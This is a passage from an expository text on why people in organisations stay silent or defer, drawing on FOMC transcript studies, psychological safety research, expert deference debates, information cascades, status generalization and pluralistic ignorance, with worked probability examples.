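Fed staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff erased the tapes afterward. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open, most members learned that the staff had also typed up the recordings and kept the copies. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended this to all future meetings. Greenspan had told Congress that discussion would suffer if members worried about publishing their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless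 potentially valuable, notions". Economists could now compare how members talked when they believed they were speaking in private with how they talked when they knew their words would be published.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to compare meetings before and after 1993, and found that members became less likely to voice dissent from the chair. Swank and colleagues counted the cases among voting members, excluding 1993. Members voiced disagreement on 48 of 325 opportunities in the 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992, and on 27 of 320 in the 32 meetings from 1994 to 1997. Dissenting votes fell from 35 to 13, and those by governors from 16 to 2.

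There doesn't seem to have been less to argue about in the later years. Swank and colleagues found that the committee changed interest rates ten times in the second period and only five times in the first, and that its decisions in the second period departed more often from what standard formulas would have recommended. But the committee's membership also changed, and a comparison of two periods can't separate the effect of publication from everything else that happened around the same time.

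#### New members and old hands

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) reasoned in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* that publication should matter most to people who still had reputations to make. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis reserve bank, had similarly remarked that a young president with a career to build and a family to feed tends to be milder in opposing the governors. If publication caused the change, members new to the Fed should have changed more than those who had been there for decades. Comparing the two groups within the same meetings also removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone at once, such as a recession.

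The three economists used the transcripts of meetings from 1989 to 1997 and focused on the 19 members who were serving when the news broke. A computer program sorted the words into 40 topics, such as inflation or trade, and measured how much attention each speaker gave each topic. They analysed the two main parts of the meeting separately. In the first, members present views on the economy that they have prepared over several weeks. In the second, the chair proposes a policy and the others respond.

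In the policy discussion, members used 30 percent more words after 1993 but made 16 percent fewer statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions. They had begun to read out prepared remarks. Newcomers changed most, cutting their statements by a further 34 percent of the earlier average and their questions by a further 52 percent, compared with colleagues who had twenty more years in the Fed. They also covered fewer topics.

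Hansen and colleagues also estimated that newcomers became more likely to go along with Greenspan's proposal. Their probability of not dissenting rose by about three percentage points relative to colleagues with twenty more years in the Fed. This estimate is weaker than the others, partly because it infers disagreement from the topics a speaker covered. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade's direct record of who had disagreed, the change among newcomers went in the same direction but was too small to distinguish from chance. It is well established that newcomers took less part in the debate, but less certain that they hid their disagreement with the chair.

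Publication also brought gains. In the prepared discussion of the economy, newcomers increased their use of numbers by 48 percent more than the veterans did, and they raised a wider range of topics. The prospect of publication seems to have made them prepare more. They also became more influential, in that their topics at one meeting better predicted what their colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, discussed at the next. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost none of these differences, so an older trend is unlikely to explain them.

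Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. That is plausible, but their influence score tracks topics, not opinions. Greenspan might have taken up a newcomer's topic and rejected her view of it. The score also can't capture questions that members never asked. Hansen and colleagues accept that their results don't prove that interest-rate decisions improved.

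Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to estimate how publication affected the decisions themselves. They used 5,570 recommendations that 102 members made between 1970 and 2008, and built a statistical model of what each member knew, wanted and cared about. They also found that disagreement fell after 1993. Yet in their model, publication on the whole made members more likely to recommend the right policy. It improved recommendations in recessions and worsened them in booms, and recessions were more frequent in their data. Members who wanted to look competent and unbiased held back some of their personal leanings towards higher or lower rates, which had been causing mistakes. The result depends heavily on the model, because nobody can directly observe which policy was right at each meeting. Still, it suggests that some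 of the dissent a group loses may not have been useful.

#### Debate that moves elsewhere

Some of the missing disagreement may have moved out of the recorded meeting. Swank and colleagues predicted that members who expected publication would settle their differences beforehand. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described something like this. The governors met without the regional presidents on the Monday before the committee meeting, and he thought their discussion was a much truer exchange than the prepared speeches of the next day.

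Governors arguing on Mondays can't explain everything, because when Hansen and colleagues left the governors out of their analysis, the changes among the remaining newcomers became stronger. But Iaryczower and colleagues found that disagreement fell by about ten percentage points among governors, more than twice the fall among presidents, which fits that explanation. Both effects were probably at work. A governor who objects on Monday has voiced a concern, but the twelve regional presidents don't hear it.

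The Bank of England later adopted a compromise. Its policy committee met for two days, debating freely on the first and reading out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting. This gives members a reason to prepare well, and they can still raise a half-formed doubt on the first day without having it published.

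### Rules people learn about speaking up

Most employees don't work out the risks afresh each time. They rely on general rules about when it is safe to speak, many of which they learned before they met their current boss. James Detert and Amy Edmondson called these rules implicit voice theories in a 2011 article of the same name. Drawing on interviews with nearly 200 employees of a large technology company, and then on surveys, they identified five common beliefs:

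- Criticising a process may offend the boss, who probably designed it or feels attached to it.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages a career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly kept quiet more often, even after accounting for other features of the person and the workplace. The surveys asked the same people about their beliefs and their silence, so some respondents may have adopted a belief afterwards to justify having kept quiet. But if the beliefs come first, an approachable new manager may inherit a silent team because of how earlier managers behaved.

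The belief that people need solid data before raising a concern does particular harm. The engineer with a 20 percent chance of being right has, almost by definition, no solid data. She could perhaps get some by mentioning her suspicion to a colleague who knew where to look, but if she holds this belief, she won't mention it until she has the data.

The Ivey Business Journal describes this problem at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, where mistakes can cost lives. Senior reviewers checked analysts' reports for errors and tended to treat any question about their comments as a challenge. Analysts became reluctant to argue for their findings in case they angered a reviewer who could harm their careers. Some thought it was "occupational suicide" to suggest a different way of handling a task. But keeping quiet could also hurt an analyst's standing, because senior staff often took the lack of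 a strong defence as proof of inexperience.

### What a leader can change

Psychological safety amounts to a group's shared estimate that w and c are low. Edmondson came to the idea through a study, published in 1996, of eight nursing units in two hospitals. She expected the better-run teams to make fewer medication errors, but the teams with better leadership and working relationships had more errors on record. She concluded that these teams were probably more willing to report and discuss mistakes, rather than more likely to make them. A research assistant who did not know the error figures then observed the units and judged how openly staff could talk about mistakes. His judgments closely matched the recorded error rates.

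The study covered only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors each had actually made. The finding still matters to anyone who judges teams by their error reports, because a manager who rewarded the units with the fewest recorded errors might have rewarded the ones that hid them best.

In later research at 16 hospitals where surgical teams were learning a new way of operating on the heart, she found that team members spoke up more easily when the surgeon explained why their contributions mattered and played down differences of rank. In 2006 she and Ingrid Nembhard reported that in 23 intensive care units for newborns, doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. Rank made less difference where the unit's leaders invited and appreciated other people's views.

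None of these studies can rule out that good leaders end up with outspoken staff for other reasons. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues addressed this problem in an experiment published in 2014. They randomly assigned 55 medical students to assist a senior surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged their comments and questions during a simulated operation. Later in the operation, the surgeon made a mistake that the researchers had planned. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82 percent) spoke up about it, compared with 8 of 27 (30 percent) in the discouraged group.

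Because the students were randomly assigned to one manner or the other, their personalities can't easily explain the gap. The surgeon's behaviour in a single session was enough to change whether most of them spoke, whatever rules they had brought with them. The trial had no group in which the surgeon behaved neutrally, so it can't show whether the invitation helped more than the discouragement hurt. No patient was at risk, and the students would not have to work with this surgeon for years afterwards. Even with an open invitation, five of 28 students watched the mistake and said nothing.

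### When refusing looks like an accusation

Objecting can be uncomfortable even for someone who is right, because an objection can suggest that the other person is careless or dishonest. That suggestion may hurt more if the objection is correct. The psychologist Sunita Sah calls the fear of giving this impression insinuation anxiety. In a study she describes in *Why Knowing the Right Answer Isn’t Enough*, participants received advice from someone who admitted that he would profit if they took it. They trusted the advice less than people who heard no such admission, but they followed it more often. After his admission, rejecting the advice felt like calling him corrupt.

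These participants had noticed the problem, and nobody had persuaded them that the advice was good, but they complied because refusing had become rude. Airline first officers, the junior pilots in the cockpit, likewise mention fear of spoiling their relationship with the captain as a reason for not correcting him. Insinuation anxiety belongs in c in the rule for one speaker, the burden a person bears whether or not she is right, so forgiving people's mistakes does nothing to reduce it.

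Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain reported in 2013 that people were less likely to follow advice they distrusted if they could decide in private, could change their minds later, or heard about the adviser's interest from somebody else. In each case, refusing the advice was a less direct sign of distrust to the adviser. A workplace can do something similar by having a second person review every calculation, so that asking for a review doesn't come across as an accusation.

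Sah also thinks that people overrate their own courage. Most say confidently that they would refuse if a boss told them to do something unethical, because they imagine a calm decision and leave out the social pressure of the moment. If she is right, surveys that ask employees whether they would speak up will give figures that are too high.

### Is the fear accurate?

The engineer in the example stayed silent because she thought she would lose 30 if she was wrong. If she would actually lose only 10, her expected loss from speaking is 0.8 × 10 + 5 = 13. That is less than the gain of 20, so her silence is a mistake even from a selfish point of view.

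People do seem to overestimate such costs in some settings. Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change*, studied Americans who break with their own party on one issue. In one experiment, 500 Democrats and Republicans considered an issue (abortion, immigration or gun control) on which they held their party's usual view. Some predicted how a fellow party member would treat them if they switched sides. The others reported how they would treat a fellow member who had switched.

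Across ten studies of 4,535 people, those predicting others' reactions expected more rejection than the others reported, by an average of 0.87 standard deviations. If both sets of answers follow bell curves of the same width, the average prediction was harsher than about 80 percent of the reactions. In a separate survey of 131 people who had actually moved away from their party's view in the past year, those who expected harsher treatment were somewhat more likely to say they now kept their opinion to themselves.

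Spelman and colleagues think that dissenters worry too much about seeming disloyal. When they asked people to reflect on their past loyalty to the party before predicting how disloyal they would seem, the predictions became more accurate, though still too pessimistic. This suggests that a worried critic could mention a shared goal before objecting. Doing so may help the critic more than the audience, who were less suspicious than critics expected.

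Nicole Abi-Esber and colleagues reported in 2022 that fewer than 3 percent of people told a survey-taker about a visible smudge of food or ink on her face. In their experiments, people underestimated how much others wanted to hear such criticism, partly because they thought about their own discomfort rather than how useful the information would be.

Most of this evidence comes from encounters that carried little risk. The participants in Spelman and colleagues' studies were mostly strangers or slight acquaintances, they dealt with each other in pairs, and nobody could fire or promote anyone. People may also overstate their tolerance when they describe how they would treat a dissenter, although some of the studies used live conversations.

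The evidence of real penalties is better where one person has power over another. In the Institute of Business Ethics survey, 46 percent of employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered for it. Ethan Burris found in 2012 that managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those who spoke in support of it, and were less likely to back their ideas. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2026) found in *How Monetary Policy Is Made* that even among Federal Reserve governors and presidents, those who dissent have much less influence on policy at later meetings.

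Dissent at the Fed also has little immediate effect. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), the final decision follows the chair's preferred change in interest rates almost one-for-one, while other members' preferences influence it only weakly. A member who expects dissent to reduce their influence later and change little now is right.

Exaggerated fear and real punishment can both be common, because the penalties are so unequal. Suppose that 95 objections out of 100 bring no penalty and the other five each bring a penalty of 600, perhaps a lost promotion. The average penalty is 30, the same as in the engineer's example. The engineer is right to worry, because she can't tell in advance which objections will be punished, even though a typical colleague would say he doesn't mind criticism. Studies that compare predictions with average reactions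 between strangers can miss a rare but severe penalty.

Surveys of people who spoke up have the opposite weakness as evidence of what the silent ones would have faced. Those who spoke may have had more tolerant bosses, in which case the silent ones had more to fear. Or they may have raised more serious matters, such as fraud, which provoke more retaliation than doubts about a deadline. Neither kind of study shows how risky a typical objection is in a typical workplace.

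How a manager should respond depends on whether employees exaggerate the danger of speaking up. If they do, it may be enough to invite comments and let people see that earlier critics came to no harm. If they are right about the danger, encouragement alone will lead some of them into penalties they had sensibly avoided, and their colleagues will see what happened. So before telling the staff that they have nothing to fear, a manager should find out how the last few people to object have fared, including whether anyone still listens to them.

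## Deference to people who seem to know more

Some people who have no penalty to fear still withhold criticism because they assume that the better-qualified person who made the decision has already considered the point. For example, a trainee doctor on a ward round might notice that a dose looks high for the patient's weight but say nothing, because the consultant who chose it has thirty years' experience and she assumes he had a reason.

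This is deference, which means adopting or acting on another person's judgment because that person seems more likely to be right. It doesn't require normative influence, since the trainee might defer even if nobody could find out what she thought. Deference is usually sensible. A patient who ignored all medical advice that surprised him would do worse than one who followed it. But it can also stop someone from sharing a useful fact with the one person who could act on it.

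### How far to trust the expert

Suppose that the consultant answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time, and the trainee 70 percent of the time. Their judgments are independent, which means that the trainee is no more likely to be wrong when the consultant is. This time they disagree, so exactly one of them is right:

- The consultant is right and the trainee wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.
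- The trainee is right and the consultant wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.

The trainee and the consultant disagree 34 percent of the time, and the consultant is right in about 79 percent of those cases (0.27/0.34). The trainee should therefore trust his judgment over her own when they disagree.

But the disagreement has also raised the chance that he is wrong from 10 percent to 21 percent. If a wrong answer would do 1,000 worth of harm, a second blood test that costs 50 and settles the matter would prevent about 206 worth of harm on average, about four times its cost. The consultant might well order the test if he knew that a colleague had independently reached the opposite answer, and only the trainee can tell him. So she has a good reason to speak even if she thinks he is probably right.

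The case for speaking gets stronger if other trainees have the same doubt.

| Trainees who independently disagree with the consultant | Chance that he is right |
|---|---|
| None consulted | 90% |
| One | 79% |
| Two | 62% |
| Three | 41% |

Suppose three trainees each disagree with a consultant. Each knows only her own view, and correctly thinks the consultant is more likely to be right. If all three therefore say nothing, the team goes ahead with an answer that is probably wrong, although nobody has reasoned badly. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority*, 1,000 people who are only slightly better than chance at mental arithmetic each do the same sum alone and all get the same result. Their answer is more likely to be right than a conflicting one from an expert who is right 90 percent of the time.

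These figures assume that the trainee and the consultant judge independently. If the consultant has seen everything the trainee has seen, and weighed it with more skill, the trainee's disagreement mostly suggests that she has made a mistake, and his chance of being wrong stays near 10 percent. So when she thinks that he must already have considered her point, she is guessing about what he knows. That is a good guess if her doubt comes from the patient's chart or a textbook, which the consultant has read, but a bad one if the patient told her that morning that he had lost ten kilos since anyone last weighed him.

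She doesn't have to guess, because she can ask the consultant whether he knows about the ten kilos. The question takes five seconds and doesn't commit her to any view about the dose. If he knows, she can defer to him in good conscience. If he doesn't, her question tells him, and he can judge what it means better than she can.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about what a person who defers should do with her own reasons. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Linda Zagzebski (2017) argues that when someone judges that an authority is more likely than she is to answer a question correctly, the authority's opinion replaces her own reasons on that question instead of being added to them. She can still use those reasons for other questions.

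Zagzebski adapted this idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against her hurry or the size of the fine.

The main argument for replacing one's reasons is that it makes one right more often. Suppose the trainee usually sides with the consultant but sometimes sticks to her own answer when she feels confident. When they disagree, she is right 79 percent of the time if she sides with him and 21 percent if she sticks to her own answer. If she has nothing else to go on, each exception makes her less likely to be right.

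Zagzebski also cites experiments in which rats did better than people for this reason. If a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red the rest, a rat learns to choose green every time and is right 75 percent of the time. People tend to guess green on about three quarters of the rounds, so they are right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, thinks this argument fails. Someone who keeps her own reasons but always lets the expert's word outweigh them will get the same results as someone who sets her reasons aside. A better policy than always following the expert is to follow him unless one knows he is wrong or finds his answer highly doubtful. A person can do that only if her own reasons still count.

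Zagzebski and Lackey also disagree about outrageous advice. Zagzebski imagines a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life, and says the patient can stop regarding the physician as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can only reach this conclusion by comparing the instruction with what he already knows about pills, which is the weighing of evidence that Zagzebski wants to rule out.

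Lackey also worries about people who defer in this way for years. They have little reason to look for evidence or listen to anyone who disagrees with the authority they trust, so if they eventually lose that trust, they have almost no other basis for their beliefs.

Lackey thinks an expert should be treated as an adviser, whose word is one piece of evidence, often a very strong one. Jurors treat experts this way when they hear one scientist for the prosecution and another for the defence, and they would be largely unnecessary if an expert's opinion settled the matter. An adviser should also be able to explain his advice. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer only because a competent colleague told her so. She hasn't seen the scans and knows nothing else about the case. The diagnosis is true, and she may even know that it is, but she shouldn't be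 giving it as his doctor because she couldn't answer his questions about it. If Lackey is right, a trainee who asks a consultant for his reasons is using an expert properly and not challenging his position.

Some people can't evaluate an expert's reasons at all, and the philosopher John Hardwig has argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert must sometimes be blind. For example, a juror who knows nothing about gunshot residue can't judge what a forensic scientist says about it. Lackey answers that the juror may still have good evidence that the scientist is reliable, and can give the scientist's testimony so much weight that it practically decides the question.

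#### A fact that the expert lacks

The disagreement matters less when a layperson knows something the expert doesn't. On Lackey's view, the trainee weighs the patient's weight loss together with the consultant's opinion. She may conclude that he is wrong or that he is probably still right, but either way she can tell him about the weight loss.

On Zagzebski's view, as long as the trainee thinks the consultant is more likely than she is to choose the right dose, she should believe that his dose is right, and the weight loss should not affect this belief. But she still knows about the weight loss, and Zagzebski gives no reason to hide it. Learning that he doesn't know about it could also lead her to stop treating him as an authority on this dose. According to a review of Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities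 in her sense. A driver who trusts her GPS about the best route can still see that the bridge ahead has collapsed.

The danger in Zagzebski's approach is probably practical, because someone who stops using a fact to decide what she believes may also stop thinking it worth mentioning.

Grundmann agrees with Zagzebski but gives a different argument, which makes the limits of deference clearer. He argues that an expert has normally already considered the layperson's evidence, so a layperson who adds it to the expert's opinion counts it twice. For example, a pupil called Sara learns from her teacher that, according to Einstein, there is not always a fact about whether two events are simultaneous. This conflicts with her everyday experience, but Einstein had the same experience and reached his conclusion anyway, so Sara should not weigh hers against his view.

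The argument works only if the expert really does have the layperson's evidence, and Grundmann accepts this. He thinks that the expert's word replaces her reasons only when she has no reason to believe any of the following:

- She has relevant evidence that the expert lacks.
- The expert is relying on considerations from outside his own field.
- The same evidence could reasonably lead to different answers.

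Sara meets all three conditions, but the trainee who knows about the ten kilos does not. So even on Grundmann's view, the trainee should not set that fact aside.

Grundmann also ties expertise to methods. An astronomer is much better than other people at predicting when a comet will return, but no better at looking up and seeing whether it has arrived. Many of the facts that junior people hold back can likewise be seen just by looking. A technician doesn't need an engineer's knowledge of metallurgy to report a crack he has seen in a pipe.

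It can be hard to tell from outside whether an expert has considered something. In *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of this debate, Jäger (2022) retells the philosopher Józef Bocheński's story about training as a pilot. His instructor asked him to plan a long flight, and after careful calculation Bocheński chose a route and an altitude of 9,500 feet. The instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and didn't answer when he asked why. The instructor then took off in his own plane, and Bocheński followed him.

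Bocheński was probably wise to follow an instructor who knew the journey by heart. But the instructor may not have known why Bocheński had chosen the higher altitude, and Bocheński never found out what, if anything, was wrong with his plan. A question about one particular fact might have got an answer where "Why?" did not, because the instructor could have confirmed in a word that he had considered it.

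Jäger also thinks that good teachers want to show pupils where their reasons go wrong, rather than have pupils discard them. Teachers can't do this if pupils keep their reasons private. On this view, a pupil may gain from voicing a mistaken doubt even though the expert learns nothing from it. Jäger adds an argument by the philosopher Sarah Wright that experts are at risk too, because an expert who believes that his own opinion replaces everybody else's reasons will stop responding to those reasons.

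### How sensible people can copy a mistake

People defer to crowds as well as to experts. A manager who hears two colleagues favour a plan may reasonably conclude that they know something, even if neither is better informed than she is. If everyone reasons this way, the result can be an information cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines this as a situation in which someone who has seen what others did before her does best to copy them, whatever her own information suggests.

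Suppose a firm must decide whether to buy a new computer system, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The managers give their verdicts in turn, and each hears the earlier ones. Each manager also has one piece of information that she keeps to herself, such as a remark from a friend at another firm, which is right two times in three. A manager who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows her own information.

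The first manager has only her own information, so her verdict matches it. If the second manager's information agrees with her verdict, he gives the same verdict. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced, so he follows his own information and gives the opposite verdict. In both cases, others can infer his information from his verdict.

If the first two verdicts are the same, the third manager should agree with them even if her own information points the other way, because with two pieces of information against one, they are still right with probability 2/3. She would have agreed whatever she knew, so the fourth manager learns nothing from her verdict. He is in the same position she was in, as is everyone after him, so a cascade has begun. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out, and the third manager decides as if she were the first.

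The chance that the firm settles on the wrong answer follows from what can happen to each pair of verdicts:

- Both are right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.
- Both are wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.
- They differ with probability 4/9, and the process starts again.

Only matching pairs settle the matter, and they make up 5/9 of all pairs. Of these, (1/9)/(5/9), or one in five, are wrong.

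That is better than the one-in-three error rate of a manager deciding alone, but the group uses little of what its members know. A cascade starts after 3.6 verdicts on average, and after that nobody's private information affects the decision, no matter how many people are still waiting to speak. If 25 managers had revealed their private information and gone with the majority, they would have chosen wrongly only about 4 percent of the time.

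Bikhchandani and colleagues used this model to explain why people in one place often behave alike and why fashions can collapse suddenly. A thousand people may be following the information of two, and anyone who realises this knows that the crowd's behaviour is weak evidence. A small amount of new public information may therefore be enough to reverse it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) write in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of thirty years of this research, that a cascade can block learning completely.

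A cascade can start even sooner if a respected person speaks first. Suppose a leader who is right 90 percent of the time opens a meeting with ten colleagues who are each right 70 percent of the time. The first colleague to disagree privately should still think the leader has a 79 percent chance of being right, so he agrees aloud. He would have agreed whatever he privately thought, so the next colleague learns nothing from his answer and is in the same position. All ten endorse the leader's view, and the group is wrong 10 percent of the time, the same as if the leader had decided alone. If the ten had written down their answers before the leader spoke, and the group had overruled the leader whenever at least seven of them disagreed, it would have been wrong about 4.5 percent of the time.

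#### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns of coloured balls. In each round, participants took turns privately seeing a ball drawn from the same urn and then guessing aloud which urn it was. Anderson and Holt paid those who guessed correctly. If the first guesses matched, it made sense for later participants to repeat them, whatever ball they had seen. A cascade formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses leaned far enough one way.

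Participants had good reason to be accurate and no obvious reason to please each other, so the experiment shows that people can start to suppress what they know without any threat of disapproval. It doesn't prove that they were calculating probabilities. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) ran their own experiment to test this and found little sign of such calculation. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their participants' guesses much better.

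If Huck and Oechssler are right, cascades may be less common than the theory predicts, and this could be good for groups. A third manager who follows her own information against two colleagues will be right only one time in three, so she would do better to agree with them. But her verdict gives the fourth manager some evidence he would not otherwise have had. The first person to object in a meeting similarly puts herself at a disadvantage, and most of the benefit goes to those who speak after her.

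Rewards for conforming can remove this benefit. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added a version that rewarded conformity, to imitate proceedings in which people have reason to match their reports to others'. They again saw substantial cascades.

In all these experiments, participants could only announce a guess, and everyone knew how reliable a draw was. At work, people can explain their reasoning, which should make cascades easier to avoid. But they also know less about how well informed their colleagues are, so they may hear three confident verdicts without realising that two of the speakers were copying the first.

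### Giving evidence instead of verdicts

In the computer system example, the third manager could have stopped the cascade by saying that she would vote to buy because both her colleagues had, but that her own information was against it. The fourth manager would then have known that the evidence was two to one in favor of buying. If his information was also against buying, the evidence would have been balanced and he would have followed his own information. If every manager had shared their information as well as their vote, the last of the 25 would have had all of it.

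The third manager could have done this without disagreeing with anyone. Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes voicing a concern from disagreeing, and the distinction matters most for people who defer. The trainee who reports the patient's weight loss can also say that she trusts the consultant to choose the dose.

People who explain their reasons also give listeners information that a conclusion alone leaves out. If three engineers say a bridge is safe, it sounds as though three people have checked it. If they explain why, listeners may learn that all three read the same inspection report, which means the group has one piece of evidence, not three. Reasons also show how well supported a view is. "I think we should wait" might come from someone who is vaguely uneasy or from someone who has seen a crack in the bridge.

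Collecting judgments before the discussion also prevents cascades, because nobody has heard a verdict they could copy. Deutsch and Gerard found that people who wrote down an answer first were better at sticking to it. For preventing cascades, it matters more that the group learns what each person thought before anyone else had influenced them.

Even when people answer separately, their answers will share a mistake if they have all read the same misleading summary, and a unanimous result will look more convincing than it should. A simple vote also gives a newcomer's hunch the same weight as a specialist's measurement. A chair can reduce both problems by asking for a reason with each answer.

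Asking the leader to speak last also helps, but it isn't enough by itself. Two matching answers can still start a cascade among the junior members, and the leader may then mistake their agreement for ten independent judgments.

### When rank is mistaken for knowledge

The trainee in the earlier example knew that the consultant was right 90 percent of the time. In a real hospital, she would have to estimate that figure from his title, age and confidence, which could mislead her.

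Suppose the senior colleague is right only 75 percent of the time on this kind of question, perhaps because the drug is newer than his training. When he and his junior colleague disagree, he is then right 56 percent of the time, so her view is nearly as good as his. If she assumes from his seniority that he is right 90 percent of the time, she will estimate that figure at 79 percent. If she also underrates herself because she is junior, and thinks she is right only 60 percent of the time, her estimate will rise to 86 percent. She may then decide that her doubt is not worth asking about.

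Social scientists call this mistake status generalization. When a group sees some members as higher-ranking, people assume those members are also more competent, even at tasks unrelated to their rank. Joseph Berger and his colleagues developed the theory behind it in the 1970s. Researchers have since used it to explain patterns of influence between men and women and between officers and enlisted soldiers.

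In *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues (1998) tested whether rank in an aircraft affects how people judge someone's abilities. They gave student aviators identical biographies of two colleagues, one labelled "pilot" and the other "copilot". The students rated both people on competence, intelligence, leadership, verbal ability and teaching ability, which the researchers included because it had nothing to do with flying. The pilot got higher ratings on every measure.

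Some of this may have been reasonable. Airlines promote people partly for skill, so the label "pilot" is some evidence of ability even when everything else is equal. It's harder to see why it should be evidence of intelligence or skill with words. The students were also judging imaginary people on paper, so the study shows that rank affects people's expectations but not how much this matters in a cockpit.

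Milanovich and colleagues question whether assertiveness training would get first officers to speak up. A first officer who defers to a captain will readily assert himself with somebody of lower rank, which suggests that he keeps quiet because of the relationship and not because he is timid. Assertiveness can also backfire, because a high-ranking listener may take it as a breach of the proper relationship and not as information. In one case that Milanovich and colleagues cite, it produced more hostility instead of more attention.

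E. Paul Torrance's military study *Some Consequences of Power Differences on Decisions in B-26 Crews* (1954) examined how rank affected group decisions in American bomber crews. When a junior member had the correct answer to a problem, the crew often failed to adopt it.

A junior crew member's correct answer can get lost in two ways. He may doubt it and give it up or state it too weakly for anyone to notice, or he may state it clearly and have the others discount it because he is junior. Status generalization affects both sides because the whole crew, including the junior member, tends to share the same expectations about who is likely to be right. A remedy aimed only at the junior member would therefore leave the others' habits unchanged.

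Groups can reduce this deference by giving members better evidence of competence than rank. If a meeting begins with each person saying what they have personally checked, the others can see why they should listen to a junior engineer who has read the test report when she talks about it. She also has less reason to assume that her director has read it.

### When it is better to say nothing

A person who knows less than others should sometimes leave a decision to them. In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) showed that uninformed voters can do better by abstaining, even if voting takes no effort or money.

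In one example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that is better only if it turns out to be cheap. At least one voter knows what the alternative will cost, but nobody knows how many do. The rest think there is a 90 percent chance that it will be expensive, so an uninformed voter might think she should vote for the status quo.

Suppose that all the uninformed voters vote for the status quo. One more vote for it can change the result only if somebody has voted for the alternative. Only an informed voter would have done that, and only because the alternative is cheap. So an uninformed vote for the status quo changes the result only when the alternative is the better choice.

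If the uninformed voters all abstain instead, the informed ones decide. Even with only one informed voter, an uninformed person who votes can affect the result only by voting against him. She should therefore abstain, although she is 90 percent sure which option is better.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer think this may help explain why people already in the polling station leave some questions blank. In Illinois in 1994, 3,106,566 people voted for a governor, but only 2,144,200 voted on an amendment to the state constitution. The amendment came first on the ballot, so voters hadn't got tired before they reached it. Some of the nearly one million who skipped it may simply not have cared.

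The argument is weaker for small groups. McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, points out that a voter in a small group may well know as much as any of the others, whereas in a large election many people will know more. A member of a five-person committee who abstains because they assume someone else knows better will often be wrong about that.

The argument for abstaining also applies only to verdicts, not to facts. The uninformed voters have no information that the others lack, so the group loses nothing when they abstain. The trainee who knows about the weight loss does have such information. She could abstain if the team voted on the dose, but she should still tell them the patient's weight.

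People who have only a strong feeling that an expert is wrong have a better case for staying silent. Grundmann points out that true expert judgments often sound absurd to outsiders. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door with no car behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the third. In studies, about 85 percent of people stay with their first choice, although switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. Grundmann also cites the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who found that people who lack a skill tend not to notice that they lack it. The people most certain that an expert has made an obvious mistake may therefore include many of those least able to judge.

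Weak objections also take up time. If twelve people spend five minutes discussing a doubt, they use an hour of working time in total. If the doubt has a 1 percent chance of revealing a fault that would take 50 hours to repair, discussing it saves half an hour on average, less than the hour it takes. An expert who has to answer many such doubts may also start to dismiss them all, including an important one.

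The same doubt would be worth raising if it took less time. A two-minute private conversation with the expert after the meeting would take four minutes of working time in total, and the expected saving would still be half an hour. But if four other people at the meeting had the same doubt, none of them would hear it raised, and each could go on believing that everyone else was satisfied.

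## How a group mistakes silence for agreement

Five people at a meeting may all doubt a plan, and each may take the others' silence as a reason to drop the doubt. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately doubt something but each believes the others accept it.

Each person's silence encourages the others to stay silent. An engineer hears the proposed launch date and thinks it is impossible. Before saying so, she looks around the table and everyone seems calm. She concludes that her colleagues have thought about the date and found it reasonable, so she becomes less sure of herself, stays quiet and tries to look calm too. The man opposite, who also thinks the date is impossible, looks at her and reaches the same conclusion. This differs from an information cascade, in which people copy choices that others have announced, because here nobody has announced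 anything. The group can still approve a date that none of its members believes in.

The loop depends on the engineer mistakenly assuming that the others' calm faces, unlike her own, hide no doubts.

### Confused students and worried directors

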